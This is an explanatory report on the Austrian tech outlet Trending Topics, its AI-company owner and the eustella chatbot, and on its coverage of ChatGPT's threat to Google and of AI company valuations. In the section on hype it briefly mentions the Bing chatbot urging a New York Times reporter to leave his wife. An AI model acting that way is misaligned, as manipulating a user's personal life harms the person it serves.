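# Jakob Steinschaden and Trending Topics on ChatGPT and the generative AI boom

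## Jakob Steinschaden, Trending Topics and the published record

Jakob Steinschaden is an Austrian technology journalist who founded, with Bastian Kellhofer, Trending Topics, a Vienna-based online outlet about startups and technology. Since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the outlet has covered the boom in generative AI (software that produces text, images, code or video in response to a request) in commentary, market analysis, news reports and podcasts. Steinschaden also has a business stake in the boom, because he holds equity in the AI company that took over Trending Topics in June 2025 and launched a ChatGPT competitor called eustella in 2026.

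Before Trending Topics, Steinschaden worked in magazines. The late-2014 masthead of bestseller, from the Austrian publisher Manstein, lists Steinschaden on the editorial staff and Kellhofer as one of the issue's writers. Trending Topics must have started soon afterwards, since EU-Startups, in *Startup-focused publication Trending Topics acquired by Vienna-based AI company newsrooms.ai* (2025), credited it with about a decade of work on the European startup scene. An undated speaker's profile, *Bastian Kellhofer*, describes the co-founder's main tasks as building the company and raising its revenue. Kellhofer's earlier work, according to the profile, included five years as an editor at the publishing group News, the relaunch of a business magazine and the founding of a content agency.

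The outlet publishes in German and English, and the English edition, Trending Topics International, aims mainly at Central and Eastern Europe. ECN's *Trending Topics*, an undated self-description on the site of an Austrian university entrepreneurship network, calls the outlet one of the leading innovation portals in the German-speaking world and lists its subjects as startups, crypto, sustainability and mobility. The outlet also has a podcast, a second portal called Tech & Nature for sustainability and technology, and events that bring founders together with corporate managers. Neither the self-description nor the shorter description in Kellhofer's profile, which lists startups, mobility and blockchains, includes AI among the subjects, so both texts probably predate the boom, or at least the outlet's turn towards it. When the new owner arrived in 2025, EU-Startups reported that coverage would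 focus increasingly on AI.

The outlet's sources of income are only partly on record. It sells sponsored articles, which are labelled as paid for by the company concerned. Events are probably a second source. No published figures show how much either brings in.

### ChatGPT and the models behind it

OpenAI, a San Francisco company, released ChatGPT as a free website on 30 November 2022. Users could type a question or request, get a fluent reply and ask follow-up questions. ChatGPT ran on a language model, a system trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce text.

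During training, the model receives the beginning of a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, usually a word or part of a word. The training software then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the piece that really came next would get a higher probability. After this is repeated over an enormous body of text, the model can continue almost any passage plausibly. To write, it picks a likely next piece, adds it to the text and starts again. In a second stage, OpenAI had people write sample answers and rank the model's attempts, then trained the model further towards the kind of answer they preferred. Neither stage checks each statement against the facts. A chatbot can therefore produce a false sentence as fluently as a true one, which was an obvious worry once people began to use it in place of a search engine.

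A model's internal numbers are called parameters or weights, and the main commercial divide in the field is over who may have them. Companies that train their own leading models are known as AI labs. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic keep their best models' weights private and sell access to the models. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. Google was in an odd position in 2022 because its researchers had published much of the underlying technique, while its income depended on advertising beside search results.

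Other developers publish the weights. Anyone with suitable computers can download these open-weight models, run them without sending data to their maker, and train them further. Mistral in Paris and Alibaba in China have built much of their reputation this way, and OpenAI and Google release some smaller models on the same terms. A small company can offer a chatbot without paying for the original training, which is by far the most expensive step. The drawback is that the developer cannot recall the weights once they are published or see what people do with them.

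### The AI company that owns the outlet

Trending Topics belongs to newsrooms.ai, a Viennese company whose software turns documents, recordings and notes into articles, press releases and social media posts. The company bought the outlet in June 2025, and Tech.eu's *Newsrooms.ai acquires Austrian tech media platform Trending Topics* (2025) reports that the price was not disclosed. Steinschaden and Kellhofer stayed on, with equity in newsrooms.ai and central roles in its product development, strategy and business development. In the announcement, which EU-Startups quoted, Steinschaden called generative AI "the new foundation of digital communication". Trending Topics was to become one of the first media brands in the world to be "co-produced with AI at its core".

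Accounts of the company's origins differ. In June 2025 both trade sites reported that newsrooms.ai had developed inside Trending Topics and split off in 2024 with its own developers and an investor, Hermann Futter, head of the Compass Group. The two texts share whole sentences, so they clearly come from one announcement and count as one source. Four months later, Tech.eu's *Austrian startup newsrooms raises €750K to transform AI-driven content creation* (2025) reported that the company had started inside Futter's Compass Group and later passed to its founding team, which Steinschaden and Kellhofer joined only through the takeover.

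According to the June version, Trending Topics had been incubating an AI business since 2024 at the latest, so its coverage had a possible conflict of interest from then on. According to the October version, the possible conflict began in mid-2025. Readers of the older articles are safer assuming the earlier date, because the two companies gave the June account themselves at the time of the deal.

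The October article reported that Newsrooms had raised €750,000 from Futter and from Hansi Hansmann, a well-known Austrian startup investor, who predicted that one person would be able to handle content creation for a whole publishing house. Newsrooms has also had public support from FFG, Austria's research-funding agency. According to FFG's project record for Newsrooms.AI, the software can use models from OpenAI and Mistral as well as Claude, because some handle technical material better and others write more creatively. The owner of Trending Topics is therefore a customer of several companies that Trending Topics reports on.

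It became a competitor of some of them in June 2026. In the Austrian business magazine trend, Steininger's *Ein Wiener Start-up als Alternative zu ChatGPT & Co* (2026) introduced eustella as an AI assistant that answers questions, does research, creates images and lets users build agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence. Subscriptions start at €5.99 a month. The article names four founders: Matteo Rosoli as chief executive, Alexander Maitz as head of technology, Kellhofer as publishing manager and Steinschaden as specialist for media and AI. The company behind eustella was AI Newsrooms Technology GmbH, which Notebookcheck's *Eustella* confirms is the legal name of newsrooms.ai. It was funding eustella from its own cash flow, though Steininger expected the project to become independent soon. Whether it has since done so is not documented.

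Eustella advertises itself as a European alternative, but only its hosting, its later training and a minority of its original models are European. The service runs in the cloud of the German provider Ionos, and the company promises that all processing stays in the EU. Steininger's list of models for the launch included Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen and OpenAI's gpt-oss, alongside Mistral's models and the image generator Flux. By October the company was further training open models itself. News.at's *Eustella* (2026), a news agency report, described the result as a 27-billion-parameter system based on freely available Chinese models. The only figures on the size of the business are the company's own. It reported 5,000 sign-ups during the closed test phase and, in the press release APA-OTS's *Vier Monate nach dem Launch im AI:AT Coworking Hub* (2026), more than 22,000 users four months after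 the launch.

The outlet's owner has a direct interest in several of the topics it covers. Newsrooms.ai benefits if publishers and press offices hand more writing to machines. Its core technology, which it calls generative engine optimisation, prepares texts so that chatbots and AI search engines pick them up, and it becomes more valuable as people move from ordinary search to ChatGPT and its rivals. Eustella needs customers to believe that open-weight models are good enough and that dependence on American companies is a problem. Not all of these interests favour enthusiastic coverage of AI, since a sceptical article about OpenAI's finances would not harm eustella and might help it.

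A smaller entanglement involves eustella's data sources. At its launch, eustella took in live data from Bitpanda, a Viennese crypto company, and from the price comparison site Geizhals. Trending Topics lists crypto among its subjects, so a business partner of its owner operates in a field the outlet covers.

None of this shows that an article was slanted. The reporting on newsrooms.ai mentions no stake by Steinschaden or the outlet in OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, and it does not give the size of his share in newsrooms.ai.

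### The front page of 28 October 2026

On 28 October 2026, six of the about nineteen items visible on the Trending Topics front page were labelled "Sponsored".

One of the six praised eustella's open-weight AI. Eustella had released version 1.5 on 20 October and issued a press release the next day, so the advertisement looks like part of the same campaign. On the same day, the page also carried an editorial item reporting that a new index marked open-weight models down. The site's owner had built a product out of such models.

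The pair is some evidence of editorial independence, though not proof. An outlet that wanted to protect eustella could easily have left the index alone, but the story dealt with open-weight models in general and would have hurt the owner far less than a critical test of eustella. The sponsored item is more awkward. The label normally means that an outside company has bought space. Here, unless the expected separation had already happened, advertiser and publisher belonged to the same firm, and a reader could not have learned that from the word "Sponsored". Whether anyone paid for the item is unknown.

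The page is weak evidence of the outlet's habits. Even if the nineteen items were a random sample of a year's output, the usual 95% confidence interval for the sponsored share would run from roughly 15% to 54%. The sample is not random, since editors choose what goes on a front page. Sponsored items may also stay up longer than news because the customer has paid for visibility, and late October may be a busy season for advertising. The sponsored share of items also doesn't show the share of income, since a conference could bring in more money than a month of sponsored articles. The page does show that Trending Topics labels paid articles, that it ran several at once, and that one of them was about the owner's product.

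### Whose words are they?

The record consists of several kinds of text, which need to be assessed differently. A commentary, such as the article on whether ChatGPT threatened Google, argues for a judgement that later events can support or contradict. In a market analysis such as "Bubble.AI", on the prices investors put on AI companies, the figures and the choice of comparison matter more than the tone. News reports mostly pass on what somebody else has found or announced. In the story about the open-weight index, for example, the low marks came from the people who compiled the index, while the outlet chose and framed the story. In a podcast it is clear who is speaking, but a guest like the AI entrepreneur Clemens Wasner speaks for himself, and a host may ask a provocative question without believing what it implies. Sponsored articles are evidence of how the outlet earns money, but not of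 what its journalists think.

Authorship is the harder problem, because some of the stored articles have no byline. An unsigned piece may be a colleague's work or lightly edited agency copy, though readers could easily assume it is by Steinschaden, a founder and the outlet's best-known voice on AI. Since 2025, a program may also have drafted the text for an editor to approve, because the outlet has announced that it will be co-produced with AI. Before its official launch, the newsrooms.ai software was already producing more than 1,000 articles a month for its users. The only safe course is to credit Steinschaden with a view where a byline, a recording or a signed post supports it, and to credit everything else to Trending Topics. Even a byline on a recent article is better evidence of who is responsible for the text than of who wrote each sentence.

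Many of the English articles are translated from German ones, and hedges can easily get lost in translation. The German "dürfte", which marks something as probable, often becomes a flat "will". FFG's record lists translation among the functions of the newsrooms.ai software, but it is not public which articles, if any, went through it. Where the two versions differ in how certain they sound, the German one is the better guide to what the writer meant.

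Missing dates are a bigger problem than missing names, because the significance of a remark depends on when it was made. If an article says that OpenAI has no convincing business model, readers need to know whether it dates from December 2022 or late 2026 to judge whether the writer was early, late or repeating the common view at the time. The archive is also only partly open, so even when a surviving article shows that Trending Topics made a claim, a gap in the archive does not prove that it never claimed the opposite.

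## A commentary on whether ChatGPT threatened Google

Within a few months of ChatGPT's release, Trending Topics published a German commentary called "Ist Chat GPT wirklich eine Bedrohung für Google? Computer says no." The title's question ("Is ChatGPT really a threat to Google?") is answered with a catchphrase from the British comedy Little Britain, in which a clerk refuses every request after consulting the computer. No byline or signed post connects the piece with Steinschaden, so its opinions count as the outlet's. The commentary predates any documented link between the outlet and an AI business.

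The commentary's contents date it to between late December 2022 and early February 2023. The writer mentions the "Code Red" at Google, which The New York Times reported on 21 December, and treats LaMDA, Google's conversational language model, as still held back, which fits a date before Google announced Bard, a chatbot built on LaMDA, on 6 February. January is the most likely month, because the writer's point about the small market share of Microsoft's search engine, Bing, makes most sense after the reports in early January that Microsoft wanted to build ChatGPT into it. *ChatGPT will not replace Google Search* (Greene, 2023), an essay that the London School of Economics republished on 27 January, responded to the same news.

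### Why Google looked safe

The commentary starts with the Code Red, an internal alarm that had Google's managers moving teams onto AI products. It then takes up a story widespread that winter, in which a startup attacks the advertising business behind Google's search engine. Mollman (2022) had told a version of it in Fortune nine days after ChatGPT's release, writing that people were used to typing a query and getting links, but a robot could now give them an instant answer. Search, the business at stake, had brought Google about $149 billion in 2021.

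Trending Topics answered by listing Google's assets. Google owned DeepMind, a leading AI lab in London, and had the language model LaMDA, so it could clearly build a chatbot. Its web index, the constantly updated catalogue that a search engine looks through, could keep a chatbot's answers current. Through Android, its phone operating system, Google could put a new product in front of billions of people. Bing had only a small share of the search market, so a better Bing would start with very few users.

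ChatGPT looked weak by comparison. Its training data ended in 2021, which made it useless for news, prices or opening hours. It was also unclear how OpenAI would earn money from it, a doubt about AI revenue that the outlet returned to in later years. The German newsletter Internet-Observatorium raised the same doubt. It pointed out that each chat cost a few cents, according to OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, and that this made pricing difficult and might push ChatGPT towards being a tool for professionals.

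Trending Topics gave two reasons why Google had not released LaMDA, its reputation and its advertising income. A company that people trust for facts has more to lose from a chatbot's false answers than a startup does. Google also earns money from paid links on its results pages, and a single written answer gives users less reason to click on anything. The worry about reputation proved justified almost at once. Google's promotional material for Bard contained a false claim about the James Webb Space Telescope, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day.

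Greene was just as sceptical but for a different reason: "Saying ChatGPT will replace search is like saying podcasts will replace universities." Greene's argument treats chat and search as different activities that hardly compete. That distinction has largely disappeared, because ChatGPT now searches the web and Google now writes answers. Trending Topics' claim about Google's strength as a company has held up better.

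### What Christensen meant by disruption

The commentary is weakest where it uses the "innovator's dilemma", a term from the Harvard business scholar Clayton Christensen. Trending Topics described a disruptive technology as clearly superior to the old one. By that standard ChatGPT was easy to dismiss, because in January 2023 it was plainly worse than Google at finding facts.

Christensen described nearly the opposite. In *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997), disruptive technologies at first perform worse on the measures that established firms' best customers care about. They are usually cheaper, smaller or easier to use, and they find buyers whom the established firms serve badly or not at all. His main example was the disk drive. Around 1980 the leading makers sold 8-inch drives to minicomputer manufacturers, who wanted capacity. The new 5.25-inch drives were slower and held less, but they fitted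 into a desktop computer. The leading firms had the skills to build the smaller drives, but their customers had no use for them and the profits looked poor, so managers invested in better 8-inch drives. The small drives then improved faster than the minicomputer makers' needs grew. Once they were good enough for those customers too, newer companies led the market. Christensen called this a dilemma because each of the old leaders' decisions had been reasonable at the time.

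Under this definition, much of the case against ChatGPT fails. An early disruptor would be expected to have flaws by the standards of search, such as outdated knowledge and false answers. ChatGPT was also good at things Google didn't do at all, such as drafting letters or explaining code. The fact that Google had LaMDA is less reassuring too, since the companies that lost out in Christensen's account often had the new technology in their own laboratories. Holding back a product to protect reputation and advertising income is close to a textbook case of Christensen's dilemma, which the commentary described quite accurately without recognising it.

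ChatGPT only partly fits Christensen's theory of disruption. Disruptors often win on price, but Google was already free to its users, and an answer from a language model cost more to produce than a page of links. The theory also has a mixed record. When the management scholars Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh checked 77 of Christensen's examples with industry experts in 2015, only seven matched all the main elements of the theory. So ChatGPT's resemblance to a disruptor in 2023 did not mean it was likely to win.

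The list of Google's assets is still relevant after the correction, because an incumbent with money, an index and Android can catch up quickly once it decides to. But the list supports a more modest conclusion than the headline's, that Google had the means to meet a threat but might not use them in time. Internet-Observatorium left open whether Google would manage to change its product or even think a change necessary.

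### The interview at the end

The commentary closes with an interview with ChatGPT, and the stored text includes its answers without comment. According to ChatGPT, OpenAI had no product to sell and relied on funding from philanthropy, grants and investment.

The first part was false, because OpenAI had been selling software developers access to its language models since 2020 and had charged for images from its image generator, DALL-E 2, since the summer of 2022. The second part was out of date. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit that relied on donations, but in 2019 it set up a for-profit company, controlled by the non-profit, that capped investors' returns. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year. By early January 2023 OpenAI was in talks to sell shares at a valuation of $29 billion, according to a Wall Street Journal report linked in the notes for *#203*, an episode of a German technology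 podcast. On 1 February OpenAI began selling a ChatGPT subscription for $20 a month.

The 2021 limit on the training data does not explain the error about products, since OpenAI's paid service for developers was older than that. A likelier explanation is that much of the text on the web described OpenAI as a non-profit research laboratory, and the model produced a similar description. The writer had just warned readers about ChatGPT's old data, and then let it describe OpenAI's current finances. The false answer also supported the commentary's argument. It was fair to call the business model unclear, but OpenAI already had a product and paying customers.

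In fairness, interviews with ChatGPT were a popular newsroom joke that winter, and readers may have taken this one as a demonstration of the software. The stored text may also lack a caption or introduction that the original page had. Still, a one-sentence correction would have made the interview a good example of how fluently a chatbot gets things wrong.

### Google's response and the figures for 2026

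Google did use its assets, though it began badly with Bard. It merged its two main AI research groups into Google DeepMind in April 2023 and renamed Bard Gemini in February 2024. The more important change was to its search engine. In May 2023 Google announced a US test of Search Generative Experience, which put written answers above the links. Social Media Watchblog, a German newsletter, saw this as speeding up an older trend, because more than half of Google searches had already been ending without a further click since 2021. The test became AI Overviews in 2024, and AI Mode, a conversational form of search, followed in 2025. In July 2026 Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), described the two as one search experience in *Q2 2026 earnings call* and reported that search revenue had grown 17% in a year.

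Google's search revenue, which ChatGPT was supposed to endanger, grew by about 60% in four years, before adjusting for inflation. RTTNews put Google's total advertising revenue at $54.48 billion for the third quarter of 2022, the last full quarter before ChatGPT. About $39.5 billion of that came from search and related services. Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) puts revenue from search and related services at $63.35 billion for the third quarter of 2026, more than all of Google's advertising brought in during the 2022 quarter. Alphabet's net income fell by 24%, but mainly because of losses on its shareholdings in other companies.

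Growth in search revenue slowed to 12% in that quarter. Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, reported that paid clicks rose 8% and the average price of a click rose 4%, which together account for the 12%. Clicks had risen 11% over the first nine months, so their growth was slower in the third quarter than in the first half of the year. Pichai told investors that the number of searches was growing faster than at any time in five years. If both are right, people are searching more but not clicking on advertisements to the same extent, which roughly fits the commentary's point about advertising income, although one quarter is not enough to establish a trend.

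ChatGPT has grown faster, starting from zero. OpenAI reported more than 1.2 billion weekly users in December 2026, over 100 million of them paying, according to a Bloomberg report cited in DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. That was up from the 900 million weekly users OpenAI reported in February. Google's Gemini app has reached 1 billion users, but Xinhua does not give the period over which Google counted them, so the figure isn't directly comparable with ChatGPT's.

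The most relevant figure is also the least reliable. Schwartz (2026), in *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume*, reported that in early November Adam Fry, who leads OpenAI's consumer work on ChatGPT, put its volume of "search-like queries" at roughly a fifth of Google's. Fry was counting questions that make ChatGPT look something up on the web. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI称ChatGPT搜索量已达谷歌20%* (2026), which drew on a report in The Verge, noted that Fry did not give a source for Google's side of the comparison. Southern (2026), in *Google's Search Volume Is About 5x ChatGPT's, OpenAI Says*, added that traffic data differed from Fry's figure. Fry's definition could undercount or overcount searches. It leaves out questions that ChatGPT answers from its training alone, many of which would once have gone to Google, but it may count a conversation with five follow-up questions as five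 searches where a Google user would have typed one.

Even if the true share is half of what OpenAI reports, ChatGPT has a much larger share than Bing. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, put Bing's market share at about 3% during Google's antitrust trial in 2023, months after Bing added an OpenAI model. Trending Topics was therefore right that Bing would not bring Google down. It did not foresee that people would go to ChatGPT directly and that Bing would matter more as a supplier, since ChatGPT's web search probably still depends heavily on Microsoft's index.

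Google clearly survived, but the claim that ChatGPT was no threat is probably false. Google may have grown because it responded to the threat, and we cannot tell from its revenue figures what would have happened if it had kept LaMDA in the laboratory. At the antitrust trial, Google described AI as a potential disruptor and named ChatGPT as a possible competitor. That is weak evidence on its own, because a company accused of monopoly has reason to point to rivals. Better evidence is that Google rebuilt its most profitable product. It had been moving towards direct answers for years and might have made the same changes eventually, but their speed is hard to explain without ChatGPT.

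OpenAI has begun the startup attack on search advertising that the commentary dismissed. It now sells advertisements in ChatGPT, and in October it announced that they would include pictures of sponsored products. Fry told reporters that advertising had not hurt the product or its use. So far the effect on Google's revenue is too small to see. The headline has no time limit, so it can't be scored exactly, but over the first four years it predicted Google's income well and ChatGPT's importance badly.

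### The commentary and the hype

The commentary reads as an attempt to calm people down. A study by the communication scholar Bareis (2026), in *Ask Me Anything*, offers a way to check how far it stayed out of the excitement. Bareis examined the websites of six chatbots, public statements by 17 prominent technology figures, and 86 New York Times articles from November 2022 to August 2024, looking for recurring motifs. The result is four building blocks of ChatGPT hype:

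- **Strategic ignorance.** Companies and their admirers present chatbots as sources of knowledge, although language models predict text. OpenAI's early start page invited users to "Ask me anything".
- **The weird and eerie.** Journalists and users dwell on a chatbot's uncanny side. The best-known case is the Bing chatbot that urged the New York Times reporter Kevin Roose to leave his wife.
- **The battle.** Coverage turns the development of AI into a spectacle of giants fighting each other.
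- **Crossing the line of the normal.** Prominent people speak of AI as an apocalypse or an almost religious calling.

Trending Topics repeated the battle framing most clearly in this commentary. The headline sets one product against one company, and the text opens with the Code Red and compares the two sides' strengths. Bareis found that the New York Times used such language more than the chief executives did. Pichai, for example, told the paper that the word "race" was sometimes a cause for concern. The commentary favoured Google, but it accepted a contest as the right way to think about ChatGPT, which leaves little place for questions about copyright or how students would use the software.

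The commentary gives mixed evidence on strategic ignorance. The writer warns about data from 2021, which casts doubt on the idea of an all-knowing machine, but ends by interviewing the same machine as an informant on its maker's finances. He mentions neither uncanny chatbots nor the end of the world. This is only limited evidence of sobriety, because Roose's conversation with Bing did not appear until February 2023, and the open letter calling for a pause in AI development followed in March. Still, he could have built an article on Elon Musk's remark in early December that ChatGPT was "scary good".

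Bareis's scheme has limits as a standard for comparison. Its press articles all come from one American newspaper, and Austrian coverage may have worked differently. The categories rest on one researcher's reading, without counts of how often each motif occurs. Bareis also defines hype as exaggerated and implausible, so calling a claim hype already passes judgement on it. A prediction in January 2023 that more than a billion people would use ChatGPT every week within four years would have sounded like hype, but it would have been correct. Bareis further argues that even criticism adds to the attention that sustains a hype, and recommends ignoring the people who drive it. That advice would have ruled out Trending Topics' sceptical commentary, and it is impractical for a technology outlet whose readers were already asking whether Google was finished.

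## An analysis of AI company valuations

In early 2023 Trending Topics called OpenAI's business model unclear. By the time it published "Bubble.AI", OpenAI had substantial revenue, and the outlet instead questioned whether investors were paying too much for the company. The article, labelled an analysis, compared AI companies' valuations with their sales. OpenAI was valued at about 40 times its yearly revenue of about $2 billion. xAI, Elon Musk's AI lab, was valued at $24 billion and had no apparent revenue.

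These figures place the article in the middle of 2024. In late May, xAI announced a funding round that valued it at $24 billion. In early October, new investors valued OpenAI at $157 billion, which would have made the example out of date. June is a good guess, because press reports in the middle of that month already put OpenAI's annualized revenue at $3.4 billion. Without a confirmed byline, the argument can be attributed only to Trending Topics, not to Steinschaden. Trending Topics may already have been incubating an AI business, which would have had little to gain from a warning that AI companies were overpriced.

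### What 40 times revenue means

A revenue multiple is a company's valuation divided by its yearly revenue. At 40 times its revenue of $2 billion, OpenAI is valued at about $80 billion. Investors usually compare valuation with profit, but they use revenue for young companies that have no profit. The multiple can't be calculated for xAI because it had no revenue. xAI's investors were paying for staff, chips and Musk's ability to raise more money.

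A revenue multiple does not account for costs. Scott McNealy, who ran the computer maker Sun Microsystems, made this point in 2002 about Sun's shares, which had sold for ten times revenue during the dot-com boom. He said that to pay investors back within ten years, Sun would have had to give them all its revenue every year, leaving nothing for wages, materials, research or taxes. At OpenAI's multiple of 40, paying investors back this way would take 40 years.

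It also ignores growth, the best argument against the outlet's case. Suppose investors want a return of r a year and expect the company to trade at an ordinary multiple, m, after T years. If today's multiple is M, revenue has to grow by a factor of M × (1 + r)^T ÷ m. With a 15% annual return over five years and a later multiple of 8, OpenAI's revenue had to grow tenfold, to about $20 billion in 2029.

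OpenAI took about two years to achieve the required growth. Its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, reported in January 2026 that annualised revenue had risen from $2 billion in 2023 to $6 billion in 2024 and more than $20 billion in 2025. The price that Trending Topics used as its main example of excess therefore now looks reasonable, and perhaps cheap. The calculation favours OpenAI because it leaves out the shares issued since, which reduce early investors' stakes. A later multiple of 4 instead of 8 would double the growth required, and OpenAI has reached half of that higher target.

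### Later valuations of OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's valuation rose about as fast as its revenue. Wolf Street's *AI Makes Past Hype Cycles Look Tame* puts it at $300 billion in April 2025 and $500 billion in September, when employees sold shares to outside investors. *What OpenAI's Funding Says About Google's Value* (Peers, 2026) reports that by February 2026 investors were prepared to value the company at $830 billion. That is about 41 times the revenue Friar reported, almost the same multiple as in "Bubble.AI".

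Anthropic overtook it on the stock market. The Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) that the company was worth roughly $1.75 trillion after its first trading day, 19 November. Citing a securities filing, Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) put revenue for that quarter at $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. At that rate, annual revenue would be $68 billion, and the company's valuation would be about 26 times its revenue.

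The last column below applies the assumptions used for OpenAI in 2024 to all three prices.

| Company and date | Valuation | Annualised revenue | Multiple | Revenue needed after five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, early 2024 | $80 billion | $2 billion | 40 | $20 billion |
| OpenAI, February 2026 | $830 billion | $20 billion | 41 | $210 billion |
| Anthropic, 19 November 2026 | $1,750 billion | $68 billion | 26 | $440 billion |

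Anthropic has the lowest multiple but the hardest target in dollars, so a fall in the multiple doesn't show that the risk has fallen. Growing tenfold from $2 billion took one very popular product, but reaching $440 billion would take something larger than Google's search business, which after more than 25 years brings in about $250 billion a year at its latest quarterly rate. Several rivals are also trying to do the same thing.

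The multiple of 26 also depends on how revenue is measured. Anthropic's revenue grew about 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third, which implies roughly $33 billion for the first nine months of 2026. Based on revenue from the past twelve months, the multiple is between 46 and 50. The share price matters as much, and it moved more in a fortnight than Anthropic's business can have changed. Within a week of the listing, the shares fell below the offer price, which is equivalent to a multiple of about 22. By 4 December they were about 45% above the offer price, equivalent to a multiple of about 32.

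### Losses and spending commitments

Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, about 3% of revenue, and blamed it mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. Its net loss was $23.3 billion. FAZ's *Warum Anthropic 80 Milliarden Dollar Verlust flott wegrechnet* highlighted an $80 billion loss in the company's prospectus and linked such entries to the way technology companies finance one another.

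Most of the quarterly net loss came from convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. For example, a $1 billion note might convert into ten million shares. If the share price rises from $100 to $300, the note is worth $3 billion, and the borrower records a $2 billion loss even though no cash has left the company. A company can therefore report a large loss because investors have become more optimistic about it. The lender may record the same increase as a profit, which is later reversed if the share price falls.

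The spending commitments are more serious. Anthropic's filing disclosed about $895 billion in commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, which equals 13 years of revenue at the current rate. *AI bubble*, an encyclopedia article, lists $1.4 trillion in commitments over eight years for OpenAI and an expected operating loss of $74 billion in 2028. Those commitments equaled about 70 years of revenue at the rate of late 2025, but CNBC reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had since told investors to expect about $600 billion of spending on computing by 2030. Some commitments can probably be spread over more years or renegotiated. If they can't be and revenue stops growing, a company could run out of money even if its valuation multiple looks ordinary.

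In June 2024, at about the time of "Bubble.AI", David Cahn of the venture capital firm Sequoia used the AI industry's costs to estimate how much revenue it needed. He took the yearly rate of revenue that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, was expected to reach, $150 billion, and doubled it to cover buildings, energy and other equipment. He then doubled it again so that the customers who buy the computing power, such as AI startups, could earn a gross margin of 50%. By his estimate, the industry would need $600 billion of revenue a year to pay for what it was building. This is a better test than a revenue multiple, because a company can raise its revenue by selling below cost.

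### Can a higher price refute the warning?

Prices can keep rising in a bubble as well as in a sound boom. *Is the AI industry in a bubble*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines a bubble as a period when prices greatly exceed the value that long-term fundamentals justify. A tenfold rise in OpenAI's valuation doesn't show what value the company's fundamentals justify. Alan Greenspan, then head of the US central bank, raised the possibility of "irrational exuberance" in December 1996, when the Nasdaq index of mostly technology shares stood at about 1,300. The index passed 5,000 in March 2000 and fell to about 1,100 in October 2002. The warning looked foolish for more than three years, but anyone who bought the index on the day of the speech and held it until October 2002 had lost money.

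The opposite mistake is to assume that no evidence can count against a warning. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ noted in 2025 that we will only know whether AI is a bubble if it bursts, but some of the arguments for a bubble can be tested sooner. Futurism's *Severely Overpaid* cited an S&P Global forecast that generative AI would bring in $85 billion by 2029, and contrasted that with what Meta by itself was spending. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's annualized sales alone were four fifths of the forecast. S&P may have defined the market more narrowly, but its forecast was clearly too low. In 2025 the German broadcaster DW gave slowing adoption as one reason to fear a "hard reset". By late 2026 a quarter of US businesses used AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026), and use at work was still rising gradually.

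xAI is a harder case to score. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, took it over in February 2026 in a deal that valued it at $250 billion, ten times the figure in "Bubble.AI". Musk controlled both companies, so the price tells us little about what an independent buyer would have paid.

Investors still disagree about AI valuations. In 2025 Deutsche Bank considered the market "more sober" in many ways than in the late 1990s, but worried about whether data centres would earn back their cost (Fortune, 2025). In July 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, denied that the chip boom would end soon and used the notorious phrase "this time is different", according to Fortune. By November, an economist who had answered "not yet" in January saw a "70% chance" of a bubble. Fortune reported this two days before AI shares sold off after Anthropic's listing.

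If "Bubble.AI" meant that OpenAI could never grow enough to justify its $80 billion valuation, it was wrong on the evidence so far. But it was right that investors were betting on growth that hardly any company achieves, and investors in each later round have bet more money on such growth.

### The FTX and Nvidia reports of October 2026

In October 2026 Trending Topics published "FTX verkaufte zu früh: Anthropic-Anteil wäre bis zu 54 Mrd. Dollar wert" ("FTX sold too early: Anthropic stake would be worth up to $54 billion"). The crypto exchange FTX had invested $500 million in Anthropic before collapsing in November 2022. Its bankruptcy administrators sold the stake in 2024 for about $1.3 billion.

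Estimates of what they missed vary widely. EconoTimes' *FTX Estate's Anthropic Sale Returned $1.3 Billion; Stake Would Be $117.6 Billion* (2026) multiplied the original 7.84% by a possible valuation of $1.5 trillion, without allowing for dilution, which shrinks an old stake whenever a company issues new shares. Anthropic has issued many. At the same valuation, Trending Topics' figure of $54 billion corresponds to 3.6% of the company, less than half of the original percentage. In November, Grigera Naón (2026), in *Sam Bankman-Fried's former employer Jane Street could share in $35 billion windfall*, gave a still lower figure for the buyers' gain, which supports the German headline's use of "up to".

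Calling the sale "too early" is less fair, because the administrators had creditors to repay and no mandate to speculate on AI. Their price implied a valuation of about $17 billion, roughly 170 times the company's annualised revenue at the end of 2023, which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, put at about $100 million. That multiple is more than four times the one that alarmed Trending Topics in OpenAI's case. By the standard of "Bubble.AI", the administrators were right to sell, although the buyers made one of the best investments of the decade.

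Multiples still have some use. People tell this story about Anthropic because Anthropic succeeded, and an investor who had paid 170 times revenue for every AI startup in 2024 would also own many failures.

The other October report, "Nvidia steckt 3 Milliarden Dollar in Metas Rekord-Kapitalerhöhung" ("Nvidia puts $3 billion into Meta's record capital increase"), covered a transaction at the centre of the bubble debate, in which Nvidia invested in a company that buys its chips. WallstreetONLINE's *Nvidia steigt bei Meta ein* (2026) reported that Meta was selling $37.5 billion in new shares. The sale was part of what Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips are heading to Meta*, described as a $95 billion fundraising push. TechSpot's *Meta gets $3 billion from Nvidia* (2026) noted that two other chipmakers, AMD and Broadcom, had reportedly shown interest in the shares too.

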